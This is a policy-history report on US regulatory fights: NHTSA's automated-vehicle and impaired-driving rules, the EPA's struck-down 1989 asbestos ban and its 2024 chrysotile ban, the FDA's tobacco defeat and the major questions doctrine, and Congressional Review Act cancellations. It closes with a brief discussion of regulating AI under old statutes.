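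Some manufacturers wanted more federal regulation than the guidelines provided. Unlike guidelines, federal standards override differing state standards on the same aspect of a car's performance, and about two dozen states had introduced bills on automated vehicles. But companies such as Toyota thought it was too early for NHTSA to set performance requirements.

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. It did so without a rulemaking, using investigative powers that Congress had strengthened in 1974. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled 950 cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards against misuse of its Autopilot system. Both fixes were software updates, which cost less than replacing parts and can reach nearly every car. Recalls may therefore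 suit automated cars better than Mashaw and Harfst's criticism of older recalls suggests.

But a recall usually comes after something has gone wrong, and the agency has to write a rule to set a new requirement for a whole industry. In 1988 a federal appeals court refused to order a recall of General Motors cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early, partly because they did no worse than comparable cars.

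In 2026 NHTSA's rulemaking has mostly eased requirements. In June the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November NHTSA proposed delaying its rule on automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. The agency's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The rule demands better performance than many existing systems offer, and the main car makers' association had sued to overturn it in January 2025. The lawsuit fits Mashaw and Harfst's account, in which the industry leaves NHTSA alone when its rules only confirm existing practice.

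### The "kill switch" dispute

In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology that detects drunk or otherwise impaired drivers in new passenger vehicles. The technology must work passively, without making drivers blow into a tube, and must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 13,000 Americans that year. The agency had three years to write the rule.

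Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and many say the government could use it to turn off people's cars. Motor1's *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car* covers one such warning, which spread widely in June 2026. The 2021 law does not provide for remote control by the police or anyone else. It does require cars to prevent or limit driving when an automated system classifies the driver as unfit, and it sets no rules for the data that the sensors collect, so the objections about privacy and mistakes are reasonable.

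False alarms are the greater political danger for alcohol detectors. Americans make more than half a billion car trips a day, so a system that wrongly blocked one trip in a thousand would block more than 500,000 a day. The seat-belt interlock annoyed most drivers even when it worked as intended. An accurate alcohol detector would affect few people, and most voters have little sympathy for drunk drivers, but frequent false alarms could provoke the same kind of anger as in 1974.

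Congress has so far kept its order in place. In November 2023 Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, proposed an appropriations rider against the rule, and the House rejected it by 229 votes to 201. He tried again in January 2026 and lost by 268 to 164.

NHTSA asked for public comment on possible approaches in January 2024 but missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. The law allows it up to three more years if the technology cannot yet meet the usual legal tests for a safety standard. In July 2026, *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (Consumer Reports) and *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) rebutted the claim that the requirement was about to take effect. Manufacturers get at least two years to comply after NHTSA issues a final rule, so if it issued one at the end of 2026, they would not have to comply before the end of 2028.

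## The asbestos ban struck down in 1991 and chemical regulation

An appeals court rejected the passive restraint rule in 1972 because NHTSA's crash tests were not objective enough. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suffered a heavier defeat in 1991, when another appeals court threw out its ban on nearly all asbestos products. Asbestos is a fireproof mineral fibre that causes cancer, usually decades after people breathe it in. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but held that the EPA had not justified a ban. For the next 25 years the agency did not try to ban any other chemical already on sale.

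### What the 1976 law required

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated new and existing chemicals differently. Companies had to submit a new chemical to the EPA before selling it. Tens of thousands of older ones, including asbestos, could stay on the market without any safety testing. To restrict one of these, the EPA had to:

- find that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, a term the act did not define
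- consider the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the economic effects of a rule
- choose the "least burdensome" controls that would protect people adequately
- hold hearings at which opponents could cross-examine witnesses, much like those Congress had required of the FTC a year earlier
- support the rule with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most agency rules.

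The act's list of possible controls began with a complete ban, followed by limits on quantity or on particular uses, then warning labels, record-keeping and notices to buyers. The senator who sponsored the "least burdensome" wording said he did not want the agency to impose one control when a lighter one would work.

### Ten years of preparation

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the evidence of harm was so strong. It announced its plans in October 1979, proposed a rule in January 1986 and held hearings that year. It updated its data and allowed more cross-examination in 1988. The final rule, EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), was based on a record of more than 45,000 pages. The rule banned asbestos products in three stages from 1990 to 1996, starting with products such as roofing felt and floor tile and ending with water pipe and replacement brakes.

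Supporters of a stronger law later cited the ten years as proof that no amount of analysis could satisfy the act. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used internal EPA documents to show that analysis took much less of that time than these supporters assumed. The White House budget office blocked the ban after heavy lobbying by the asbestos industry. It then made the EPA refer asbestos to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. It argued that the EPA should act only where no other agency could.

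The delay weakened the case for a ban, because manufacturers were already giving up asbestos. American consumption fell from 240,000 tonnes in 1984 to under 85,000 in 1987. In 1986 the EPA estimated that its proposal would prevent roughly 1,000 cancer cases. By 1989 it estimated 202, at a cost of $459 million, or $807 million if substitutes did not get cheaper. Manufacturers had stopped making some of the worst products, and the agency now counted benefits over 13 years instead of 15. These totals are small compared with the 40,000 or more Americans who, by recent estimates, die from asbestos each year, because those deaths result mostly from exposure decades earlier, which a ban on new products could not undo.

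### What the court objected to

Asbestos companies and trade groups sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In October 1991, the judges unanimously struck down the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Most of the ruling concerns how the EPA had compared its options and counted lives.

The EPA had compared having no new regulation with ending asbestos manufacturing. The five versions of a ban it considered differed only in their dates. The agency had explained why labels and workplace rules would not be enough, but it had not estimated how many lives they would save or what they would cost, reasoning that no level of exposure to asbestos is free of risk. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that an agency seeking a ban must first show that each lighter control listed in the law would fail.

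The judges also objected to how the EPA discounted future lives. Economists give less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are, and the agency used a rate of 3 percent a year, but some of its figures discounted only the costs. The court wanted both discounted, which is sensible because otherwise a rule would look better every time the agency postponed it. The court also held that the EPA should discount a life to the year the disease appears, rather than stopping at the year of exposure. At 3 percent, an asbestos cancer that appears 30 years after exposure counts for only about 0.4 of a case, so the correction would have cut the value of many of the lives saved by more than half.

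The 13-year limit understated the ban's benefits because it left out every life saved after 2000. The EPA then cited those lives, without estimating their number, to justify banning products even where the cost looked excessive. The court said unquantified benefits could tip a close case but were not a "trump card". It pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would remain at risk for more than 30 years after the period the EPA had counted.

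Finally, the EPA filled gaps in its data by assuming that workers on some products faced the same exposure as workers on similar ones. It adopted these estimates only after the hearings, so opponents could not question them there. For gaskets, the estimates raised the projected number of lives saved from about 7 to 32.

### Asbestos pipe, step by step

The ban on asbestos-cement pipe, used mainly for water mains, shows how these objections combined. The EPA estimated that the ban would cost $128 million if substitutes became 1 percent cheaper each year and $227 million if they did not. The court assumed the ban would save three lives and divided the costs by that number, which gives $43 million to $76 million per life.

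The judges said they were using the figures most favourable to the EPA, with no discounting of lives, but the agency's table gives 3.17 cases with discounting and 4.30 without. Using the undiscounted figure, the court should have put the cost of the pipe ban at about $30 million to $53 million per life, which is still extremely high. The ban would have had to save about 56 lives to be as good value as the whole rule.

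The substitutes might also have caused deaths. Builders would have replaced asbestos pipe mostly with PVC or ductile iron. The EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might pose as great a cancer risk to an individual worker as making asbestos pipe, and that the total risk from making iron pipe could be comparable. It said the iron figure was probably too high but gave no evidence. Banning asbestos pipe might therefore have saved fewer than three lives, and the court thought the agency had to find out, because a death caused by a substitute counted as much as one caused by asbestos.

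The table gives the court's figures for five product groups. The brake figures come from the EPA's tables and assume that substitutes get cheaper.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 103 | $26 million | about $0.25 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Roof and other coatings | 3.3 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
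| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The court said in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks could be expected to kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, more than twice the number of deaths that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent.

Brakes accounted for most of the ban's benefit at a small fraction of its cost. The court called the EPA's work on brakes the agency's most impressive, but struck down that part of the ban too. A study the agency had commissioned from an engineering society did not establish whether substitutes were safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes, and one of its authors testified that extra crash deaths would outweigh the cancers prevented. The EPA had answered that NHTSA would soon regulate the new brakes. Rothschild thinks the judges took the crash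 risk too seriously, since drivers in Europe already used substitute brakes.

### Overreach or a demanding court?

The EPA lost because the court found its evidence insufficient, not because the ban exceeded its legal power. The court upheld the decision to use the 1976 act against a hazard found in many industries. It also let the agency treat all types of asbestos fibre as equally dangerous and ban uses that nobody had yet invented. The ban on products that had left the American market by July 1989 survived. The EPA could try again without new permission from Congress, which it would have needed after a loss under the major questions doctrine.

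The ban doesn't seem to have failed for lack of public support. The opposition came mainly from the asbestos industry and the White House budget office, and the ruling shocked doctors and environmental groups. The charge of overreach best fits the bans on asbestos pipe and shingles, where the EPA was willing to accept almost any cost to eliminate a small risk.

According to Rothschild, the EPA could have shown that the benefits of the whole ban exceeded its costs, but it made the ban look much worse than it was. Its officials ignored the risk to the general population, left out known harms and, against the advice of many of their own experts, assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure. They also refused to put a monetary value on a life, partly because they opposed cost-benefit analysis on philosophical grounds.

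The court also demanded too much of the EPA in places. It wrote that a ban was invalid if any other regulation would achieve an acceptable level of risk. E. Donald Elliott, the EPA's top lawyer at the time, called that burden impossible. Nakayama (1992), who agreed that the rule was flawed, warned that opponents could always propose a slightly narrower regulation. Rothschild notes that agencies normally compare three or four options.

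Still, the act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome control that worked, and the agency had no figures for any control less burdensome than a ban. A more lenient court might have excused the 13-year limit or the uncertainty about brakes, but it would have had much more trouble excusing the missing comparison.

### What the agency could have done

The EPA asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court refused, and the agency never took it to the Supreme Court. Charles Elkins, a former head of the EPA's toxic substances office, recalled that he failed to persuade his superior, Linda Fisher, to request an appeal. He believed she thought the agency was regulating more than the risk justified. An appeal could have backfired, since the Supreme Court could have imposed the Fifth Circuit's demands nationwide.

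Rewriting the rule was the safer course. Elliott thought the judges really wanted some evidence that the EPA had considered milder measures and had good reasons for rejecting them. The agency could have estimated the effects of labels and stricter workplace limits, extended its calculation past 2000 and compared the risks of substitutes. He urged the staff to try. Lynn Goldman, who later ran the office, wrote in 1994 that the ruling did not cast doubt on the scientific basis for phasing out asbestos.

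The EPA could also have regulated the products one at a time. Gaskets, pipe, coatings and shingles made up nearly nine-tenths of the rule's estimated cost but only about a quarter of its benefits. Brakes for new cars were the obvious place to start, because safe substitutes existed and the court said it might have upheld that ban if the EPA had properly considered the alternatives. The ban would have prevented only about 15 cancer cases, since most of the benefit lay in replacement brakes, but the agency would have had a rule that survived in court and time to test replacement brakes on older cars. However, each product would have needed its own hearings under an already slow procedure.

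Instead, the EPA sought voluntary agreements with manufacturers to phase out some uses. Rothschild attributes the decision mainly to politics and to demoralisation among the career staff. Elkins thought his successors had concluded that if ten years and $5 million were not enough to ban asbestos, the power was useless.

### Twenty-five years without a ban

In the 1990s EPA officials told Congress's auditors that, given the asbestos ruling, the agency would most likely not attempt comprehensive bans or restrictions on chemicals. The evidence that a defeat deterred the agency from regulating is stronger here than for the FTC, where one commissioner spoke of fearing Congress. It isn't conclusive, because the officials wanted Congress to change the law and so had reason to describe it as unworkable. But before Congress changed the law, the EPA did not attempt another ban on an existing chemical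 under the power it had used for asbestos.

State governments filled part of the gap. By the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and companies often reformulated products nationwide to meet the strictest one. The chemical industry began asking Congress for uniform federal rules, which gave Republicans a reason to negotiate.

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act with support from both parties. The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and considers it only when choosing controls. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and the special hearings. In return, Democrats accepted broader preemption of state law. If the EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot restrict it.

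Rothschild considers this a bad bargain, based on a false belief that cost-benefit analysis had doomed the asbestos ban. Officials can still understate a risk by ignoring some exposures or assuming that workers wear protective equipment. She argues that the first Trump administration did this, and a finding of no risk could now also stop the states from acting. Her criticism is persuasive but understates what the EPA gained. Under the old wording, opponents could attack any ban by pointing to a lighter control that the agency had not studied.

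### The 2024 ban on chrysotile

The EPA's second attempt was much narrower. Its *Risk Evaluation for Asbestos* (2020) covered only chrysotile, the one type of asbestos that companies still imported, and left other fibres and the asbestos already in buildings for a second part. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, including replacement brakes, several kinds of gasket and the filters used to make chlorine. Companies had from several months to several years to comply.

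The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would reconsider the ban but dropped the plan that July. Chemical trade associations argued in court that the ban went too far. The steelworkers' union wanted interim protection for more workers, and health groups wanted the EPA to ban more fibres and uses. The cases ended up in the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first ban.

On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had standing, the right to sue based on a concrete injury. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the court faulted the trade associations for not showing in time who their members were and how the ban hurt them. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the union described thousands of exposed workers but named none, and that Olin, the only directly regulated company in the case, had withdrawn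 in May. The judges did not consider whether the EPA's evidence was good enough.

Two months earlier, the same court had considered that question for methylene chloride, a solvent. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the EPA had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses in 2024 and allowed the rest under strict controls. The judges unanimously struck down the rule. They also struck down the finding of unreasonable risk behind it, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026). Congress had removed the wording that defeated the first asbestos ban, but the EPA still had to persuade the court that its evidence was sound. A better-prepared industry challenge might therefore have overturned the chrysotile ban too.

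## Tobacco: from the 1964 cigarette rule to the 2009 statute

The EPA lost its asbestos ban because its evidence had gaps, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, lost on tobacco because it lacked legal authority. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that the agency had "amply demonstrated" the danger of smoking but ruled that it had no power over cigarettes, partly because of a law that Congress had passed 35 years earlier to overrule another agency, the FTC.

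### The 1964 rule and the 1965 Act

On 11 January 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, released a report linking smoking to lung cancer. According to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, no law, agency ruling or court decision at the time required a health warning on cigarettes. Seven days after the report, the FTC proposed requiring one. By early July it had issued a final rule requiring every pack and every advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

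Tobacco companies disputed the Commission's authority and threatened to sue. They also lobbied Congress with brochures about the industry's value to the economy and to federal revenues, as the University of Delaware Library's *Cigarette Labeling* recounts. The Commission agreed to Congress's request to delay enforcement for six months. In July 1965 Congress replaced the rule with its own law, the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965).

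The Act required a milder warning, and only on packs. It barred agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1969, from requiring any in advertisements. Health groups denounced the law as too weak, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*.

Congress restricted the Commission less than it would in 1980. It overrode one rule about one product, left the Commission free to sue over deceptive cigarette advertisements, and took no position on whether the Commission could issue industry-wide rules. The broad definition of unfairness that came with the rule lasted until the Commission narrowed it in 1980.

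The same thing happened when the limit on advertising rules was about to expire in 1969. The FTC proposed a stronger warning, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials on radio and television. Congress enacted the broadcast ban itself, slightly strengthened the warning on packs, and made the bar on other package warnings permanent. It also stopped the FTC from acting on its proposal until July 1971. The chairman of the House committee behind the bill said that elected members should make such decisions, not "some agency made up of appointed officials". In 1976, after a judge ruled that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes, Congress removed that power before the agency used it.

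| Year | Who wrote the warning | What it said | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | FTC (never enforced) | Smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases | Packs and advertisements |
| 1965 | Congress | Smoking "may be hazardous to your health" | Packs |
| 1969 | Congress | The Surgeon General has determined that smoking is dangerous | Packs |
| 1984 | Congress | Four rotating warnings, one of which named lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema | Packs and advertisements |

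MacLeod and colleagues note that the 1984 warnings came closest to the Commission's original text. Congress therefore gave the Commission most of what it had wanted twenty years earlier.

### The FDA's argument

Since 1914 the FDA and its predecessor had said they could regulate tobacco only when a seller made medical claims for it. The agency abandoned that position in August 1995, when it proposed a rule to keep cigarettes and smokeless tobacco away from children. It received more than 700,000 comments, the most in its history, and issued the final rule a year later.

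The FDA's powers come from a 1938 statute on food, drugs and cosmetics. Its argument ran as follows:

1. The statute defines a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine does this, because it causes addiction, calms and stimulates people, and controls their weight.
2. Manufacturers intend these effects, even though they do not advertise them. Any manufacturer could foresee the effects, nearly all smokers smoke to get them, and the companies' own research and conduct showed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses.
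3. A cigarette also has parts that deliver a controlled amount of nicotine. It is therefore a combination of a drug and a device.
4. The FDA may regulate a combination product under its powers over drugs, its powers over devices, or both. It chose the device powers because they are more flexible. They include a power to restrict how companies sell a device that would otherwise not be reasonably safe.

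The rule banned sales to anyone under 18 and required shops to check photo identification for customers under 27. It also banned free samples, most vending machines, sponsorship of sports and concerts, and outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. The FDA focused on children because 82 percent of adult smokers had first tried a cigarette before 18, and people who do not start young rarely start later.

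The FDA did not try to ban cigarettes. This was the politically moderate choice, but it turned out to be the weakest point in the agency's legal case.

### Why the Supreme Court said no

Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued in North Carolina. The trial judge held that the FDA had jurisdiction but struck down the advertising limits. An appeals court ruled that the agency had no jurisdiction, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

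Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that manufacturers "intended" the effects of nicotine, as the FDA claimed. The statute requires any device on the market to be reasonably safe for its purpose, and it bars companies from selling a device that is dangerous when people use it as the label suggests. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that nobody could use it safely. If cigarettes were devices, the FDA would therefore have to ban them.

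Congress, however, plainly wanted cigarettes to stay on sale. Since 1965 it had passed six laws on tobacco and health, all on the assumption that people would keep buying tobacco. In the 1965 Act, it declared a policy of protecting commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with informing the public. O'Connor concluded that tobacco did not fit the 1938 statute.

The FDA had anticipated this difficulty. It argued that leaving tobacco on the market was safer than banning it, because a ban would put millions of addicted smokers into withdrawal and create a black market selling worse cigarettes. The majority answered that the statute's test was whether a product does its user more good than harm, not whether one government policy is safer than another. Chemotherapy drugs are poisonous, but they pass that test because they help the patient.

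Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought it perverse to read the statute as requiring an outright ban. The majority's reading follows the wording closely, but, strangely, it meant that stronger proof that cigarettes were deadly also strengthened the argument that the FDA could do nothing about them.

O'Connor's other main argument depended on Congress's reaction to the 1964 rule. At congressional hearings on the rule, federal health officials testified that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes. The health secretary warned that putting tobacco under the drug laws might outlaw it, which he thought the public would not accept after Prohibition. Congress considered bills to give the FDA authority but passed the labelling law instead. That law also barred every agency from requiring other health statements on packs, although label warnings are central to how the FDA regulates drugs and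 devices. O'Connor concluded that Congress had in effect endorsed the FDA's view that it lacked jurisdiction.

MacLeod and colleagues attribute the FDA's defeat "in large part" to the FTC's cigarette rule a generation earlier and the response to it. This is fair, although the FDA had been disclaiming jurisdiction for fifty years before the rule, and Congress passed several of the later tobacco laws for other reasons. Without the 1965 Act and its successors, the Court would have had much less evidence that Congress wanted to keep agencies from regulating tobacco.

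### What Congress gave the FDA in 2009

Only Congress could reverse the FDA's defeat, and in 2009 it explicitly gave the agency authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

The Act removed the conflict that had led the FDA to lose in court by putting tobacco products in a separate category from drugs and devices. The FDA now asks whether a rule is appropriate for protecting public health, considering its effects on smokers and on people who might start or quit. This test is close to the comparison of policies that the Court had refused to read into the 1938 statute. Congress also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero.

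Congress ordered the FDA to reissue the 1996 rule with few changes, which it did in 2010. The agency had exceeded its legal power in 1996, but it had not gone much further than legislators would eventually accept. Political support had also broadened to include Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, which backed the 2009 bill. The delay mattered because nicotine is addictive and most smokers start as teenagers. State laws and a 1998 settlement between the states and the tobacco companies, which ended tobacco billboard advertising, made up for some of the delay.

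### From tobacco to the major questions doctrine

Courts at the time usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, on the theory that Congress had left the agency to fill the gap. O'Connor ended her opinion by arguing that this was "hardly an ordinary case", because the FDA was claiming power over a significant part of the American economy. Congress, she wrote, would not have handed over a decision of such "economic and political significance" in so cryptic a way. She cited a 1986 article in which Breyer, who wrote the dissent, had suggested that Congress is more likely to settle major questions itself.

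In 2000 this was a supporting argument, which came after some twenty pages on the statutes. Later majorities turned it into a test that an agency has to pass. They used it in several cases where a few old words had to support a very large programme:

| Who claimed the power | The words in the statute | What they claimed it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2015 | "best system of emission reduction" | Moving the country's electricity generation away from coal |
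| Workplace safety agency, 2021 | "safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccination requirement covering 84 million workers |
| Education Department, 2022 | "waive or modify" | Cancelling $430 billion of student debt |
| President Trump, 2025 | "regulate … importation" | Tariffs of any size on goods from any country |

The government lost all four cases. The Court set out the test most fully in the first, *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). For decades the EPA had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to make power stations burn fuel more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits that no existing coal station could meet through such improvements. Owners would have had to run coal stations less, or pay for gas, wind or solar power. The EPA expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. The Court suspended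 the plan in 2016, so it never took effect.

Six justices held that an agency making a claim like this must point to "clear congressional authorization". They treated the case as a major question for several reasons. The EPA had found a sweeping new power in vague language, in a section it had rarely used. The decision concerned national energy policy, which was outside the agency's usual expertise. The plan also resembled a carbon-trading scheme that Congress had rejected several times.

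The last of these reasons went beyond the tobacco case. O'Connor had expressly declined to rely on bills that Congress rejected, and relied instead on laws it had passed. Counting failed bills against an agency is harder to justify, since most bills fail for reasons unrelated to what an existing law means. Others criticised the order of the argument. A Cato Institute essay, *West Virginia v. EPA*, supports judicial wariness of sweeping new rules under old laws, but objects that the Court's opinion paid too little attention to the statute's text and gave lower courts little guidance on which questions are major.

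### *Loper Bright* and the end of deference

The ordinary rule that O'Connor had set aside for tobacco came from *Chevron*, a 1984 case. Under it, a judge first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If not, the judge had to accept any reasonable answer from the agency, even if the judge would have read the law differently.

The Court abolished that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over fishing regulations. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that every statute has a best reading, that judges must find it themselves, and that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". The decision extended to every industry the approach the Court had taken to tobacco, as an exceptional case, in 2000.

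Agencies kept more power than the headlines suggested. Judges may still draw on an agency's reading of a statute, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was passed and has never changed it. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or to regulate where "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and properly explained its decision.

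Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that agencies know things judges do not, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. Cooley PubCo's *SCOTUS overrules Chevron* (2024) also quotes her question, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" Her worry is reasonable, because a law about a fast-changing technology will always leave gaps, but Congress can address much of it by explicitly authorizing the agency to fill those gaps.

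### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

An agency can still apply an old law to a new product and win in court. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld a rule that treated some kits for assembling guns at home as firearms under a 1968 law. The vote was seven to two, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, a strong supporter of the major questions doctrine, wrote the opinion. That rule came from the agency that already regulated guns, whereas the FDA had moved into tobacco after disclaiming authority over the industry for eight decades.

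The doctrine's standing became less certain in February 2026, when the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Roberts relied on the doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, which lists many presidential powers over imports but never mentions tariffs.

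In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), law professor Ronald Levin concludes that the major questions doctrine may matter less than people had thought. He points out that nothing in Roberts's opinion indicates that the doctrine changed the outcome. Barrett now describes it as only ordinary interpretation, so Levin considers her support nominal at best. Del Terzo's *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026) also regards the doctrine's future as unsettled.

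It would be risky for a regulator to take much comfort from this. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counts four opinions in the tariff case that embrace the doctrine, each in its own way. The main dissent, which three justices supported, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, but that exception would not help an agency that regulates American companies at home. Six justices therefore still accept some version of the doctrine, and if Barrett's version is right, the agency must still convince judges that its reading of the statute is the best one.

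### Regulating a new technology under an old statute

If the FTC used its ban on unfair practices to require a licence for every company that trains one of the most capable AI models, a court would very probably strike the rule down. The Commission has never claimed the power to license an industry, the sums at stake would be enormous, and the word "unfair" does not refer to licences. If Congress had meanwhile voted down a licensing bill, opponents could cite that too, as the EPA's opponents did.

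A rule against false claims about the safety of AI products would have a much stronger legal basis. The Commission has traditionally regulated deception, and Section 18 expressly authorises it to define deceptive practices by rule. *Loper Bright* left such explicit grants of authority intact, though judges would still decide whether a particular practice fits the statute.

An agency that stretches an old statute must also carry out all the duties that statute imposes. The FDA could argue, as it did about nicotine, that the maker of a general chatbot intends it as a medical device because the maker knows people ask it for diagnoses. The Court has never decided whether foreseeable use is enough to prove intent. But if the argument succeeded, the FDA would have to apply the safety requirements for medical devices to a product that people also use to write letters and plan holidays. Judges might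 well decide, as they did with cigarettes, that the statute does not cover the product.

Officials' statements to Congress can also be used against their agency later. The FDA's testimony from the 1960s to the 1980s was among the best evidence against the agency in 2000, because Congress had relied on that testimony when it legislated. When the FTC's chairman told Congress in April 2026 that the Commission was not a general AI regulator, he may have made it harder for a successor to claim otherwise, particularly if Congress later passes an AI law on that assumption.

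A new statute is the safest route, and the Court still allows it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's broad power to raise money for telephone and internet subsidies because Congress had given the agency enough guidance. But Congress took nine years to give the FDA power over tobacco after the Court ruled that the agency needed clear permission, even though nobody in government doubted by then that cigarettes kill.

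## Workplace injuries and broadband privacy: rules cancelled by Congress

Congress can cancel a rule much faster than it can give an agency a new power. In March 2001 the House and Senate voted on consecutive days to cancel a workplace safety rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had been working on since 1990. In 2017 Congress cancelled a privacy rule for internet providers about four months after it was published. Both times it used the Congressional Review Act, which also limits what the agency may do afterwards. A federal appeals court is now deciding how broad that limit is.

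### How a cancellation works

The Act sets out a fast procedure for rejecting a finished rule:

1. The agency sends the rule to both houses and to the GAO before it can take effect.
2. Members then have 60 days, roughly counting only days when Congress is in session, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The Act fixes the wording and leaves two blanks, one for the agency and one for the subject of the rule.
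3. In the Senate, 30 members can pull the resolution out of committee after 20 days. Debate lasts ten hours at most, and a simple majority decides. Most other bills need 60 votes out of 100 to overcome a filibuster.
4. The president signs the resolution or vetoes it.
5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule loses all force. The agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form", or issue a new rule that is "substantially the same", unless a later law specifically authorises it.

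The Senate voted 56–44 to cancel the workplace rule and 50–48 to cancel the privacy rule. Each resolution needed only a simple majority, whereas a minority could have blocked it under the ordinary procedure.

If an agency submits a rule too late in a session for Congress to have its full 60 working days, the Act gives the next session a new period. Otherwise, the 60 days would often run out before a president willing to sign took office. After a presidential election, the new Congress can usually act on rules dating back to the previous summer. The law professors Jody Freeman and Matthew Stephenson, quoted in the Sixth Circuit's *Texas Association of Business v. FCC* (2025), conclude that the Act works when the White House has recently changed parties, the new president's party controls both houses, and Congress still has time to act on some of the old administration's rules.

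Those conditions held in 2001, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Republicans have cancelled far more rules than Democrats, who cancelled only three in 2021. One common explanation is that Democrats usually want agencies to regulate more, and feared that the ban on similar rules would restrict their own appointees.

### Ten years of work on ergonomics

Ergonomics means fitting work to the human body. OSHA wanted to prevent the back strain, tendinitis and nerve damage that people develop from heavy lifting, awkward postures or repeating the same motion all day. In 1999 such injuries kept nearly 600,000 American workers off the job and made up about a third of all injuries that caused lost workdays.

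In 1990, Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole, who had ordered passive restraints in cars as Transportation Secretary, committed OSHA to addressing ergonomic injuries. The agency published an advance notice in 1992 and was circulating a draft rule by 1995. After Republicans won control of Congress, appropriations riders barred OSHA from proposing or issuing an ergonomics rule for much of 1995 and 1996, and again in fiscal year 1998. Congress also funded a National Academy of Sciences review of the science. Opponents wanted OSHA to wait for the results, but the agency published its proposed rule in November 1999.

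In the autumn of 2000 Republicans sought another rider that would leave the decision to the next president. Negotiators reached a compromise that would have let OSHA issue the rule but delayed compliance, and Republican leaders rejected it. OSHA published the final rule on 14 November, a week after the election, while Florida was still recounting its votes. The rule took effect four days before George W. Bush became president.

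### What the rule would have cost

The rule covered about 102 million workers but excluded construction, farming and shipping. Every employer had to tell workers about these injuries and how to report them. Employers had further duties only if a worker reported a job-related injury and the job involved a listed level of risk, such as lifting more than 75 pounds at once. They then had to analyse the job, reduce the hazard and train the people who did it.

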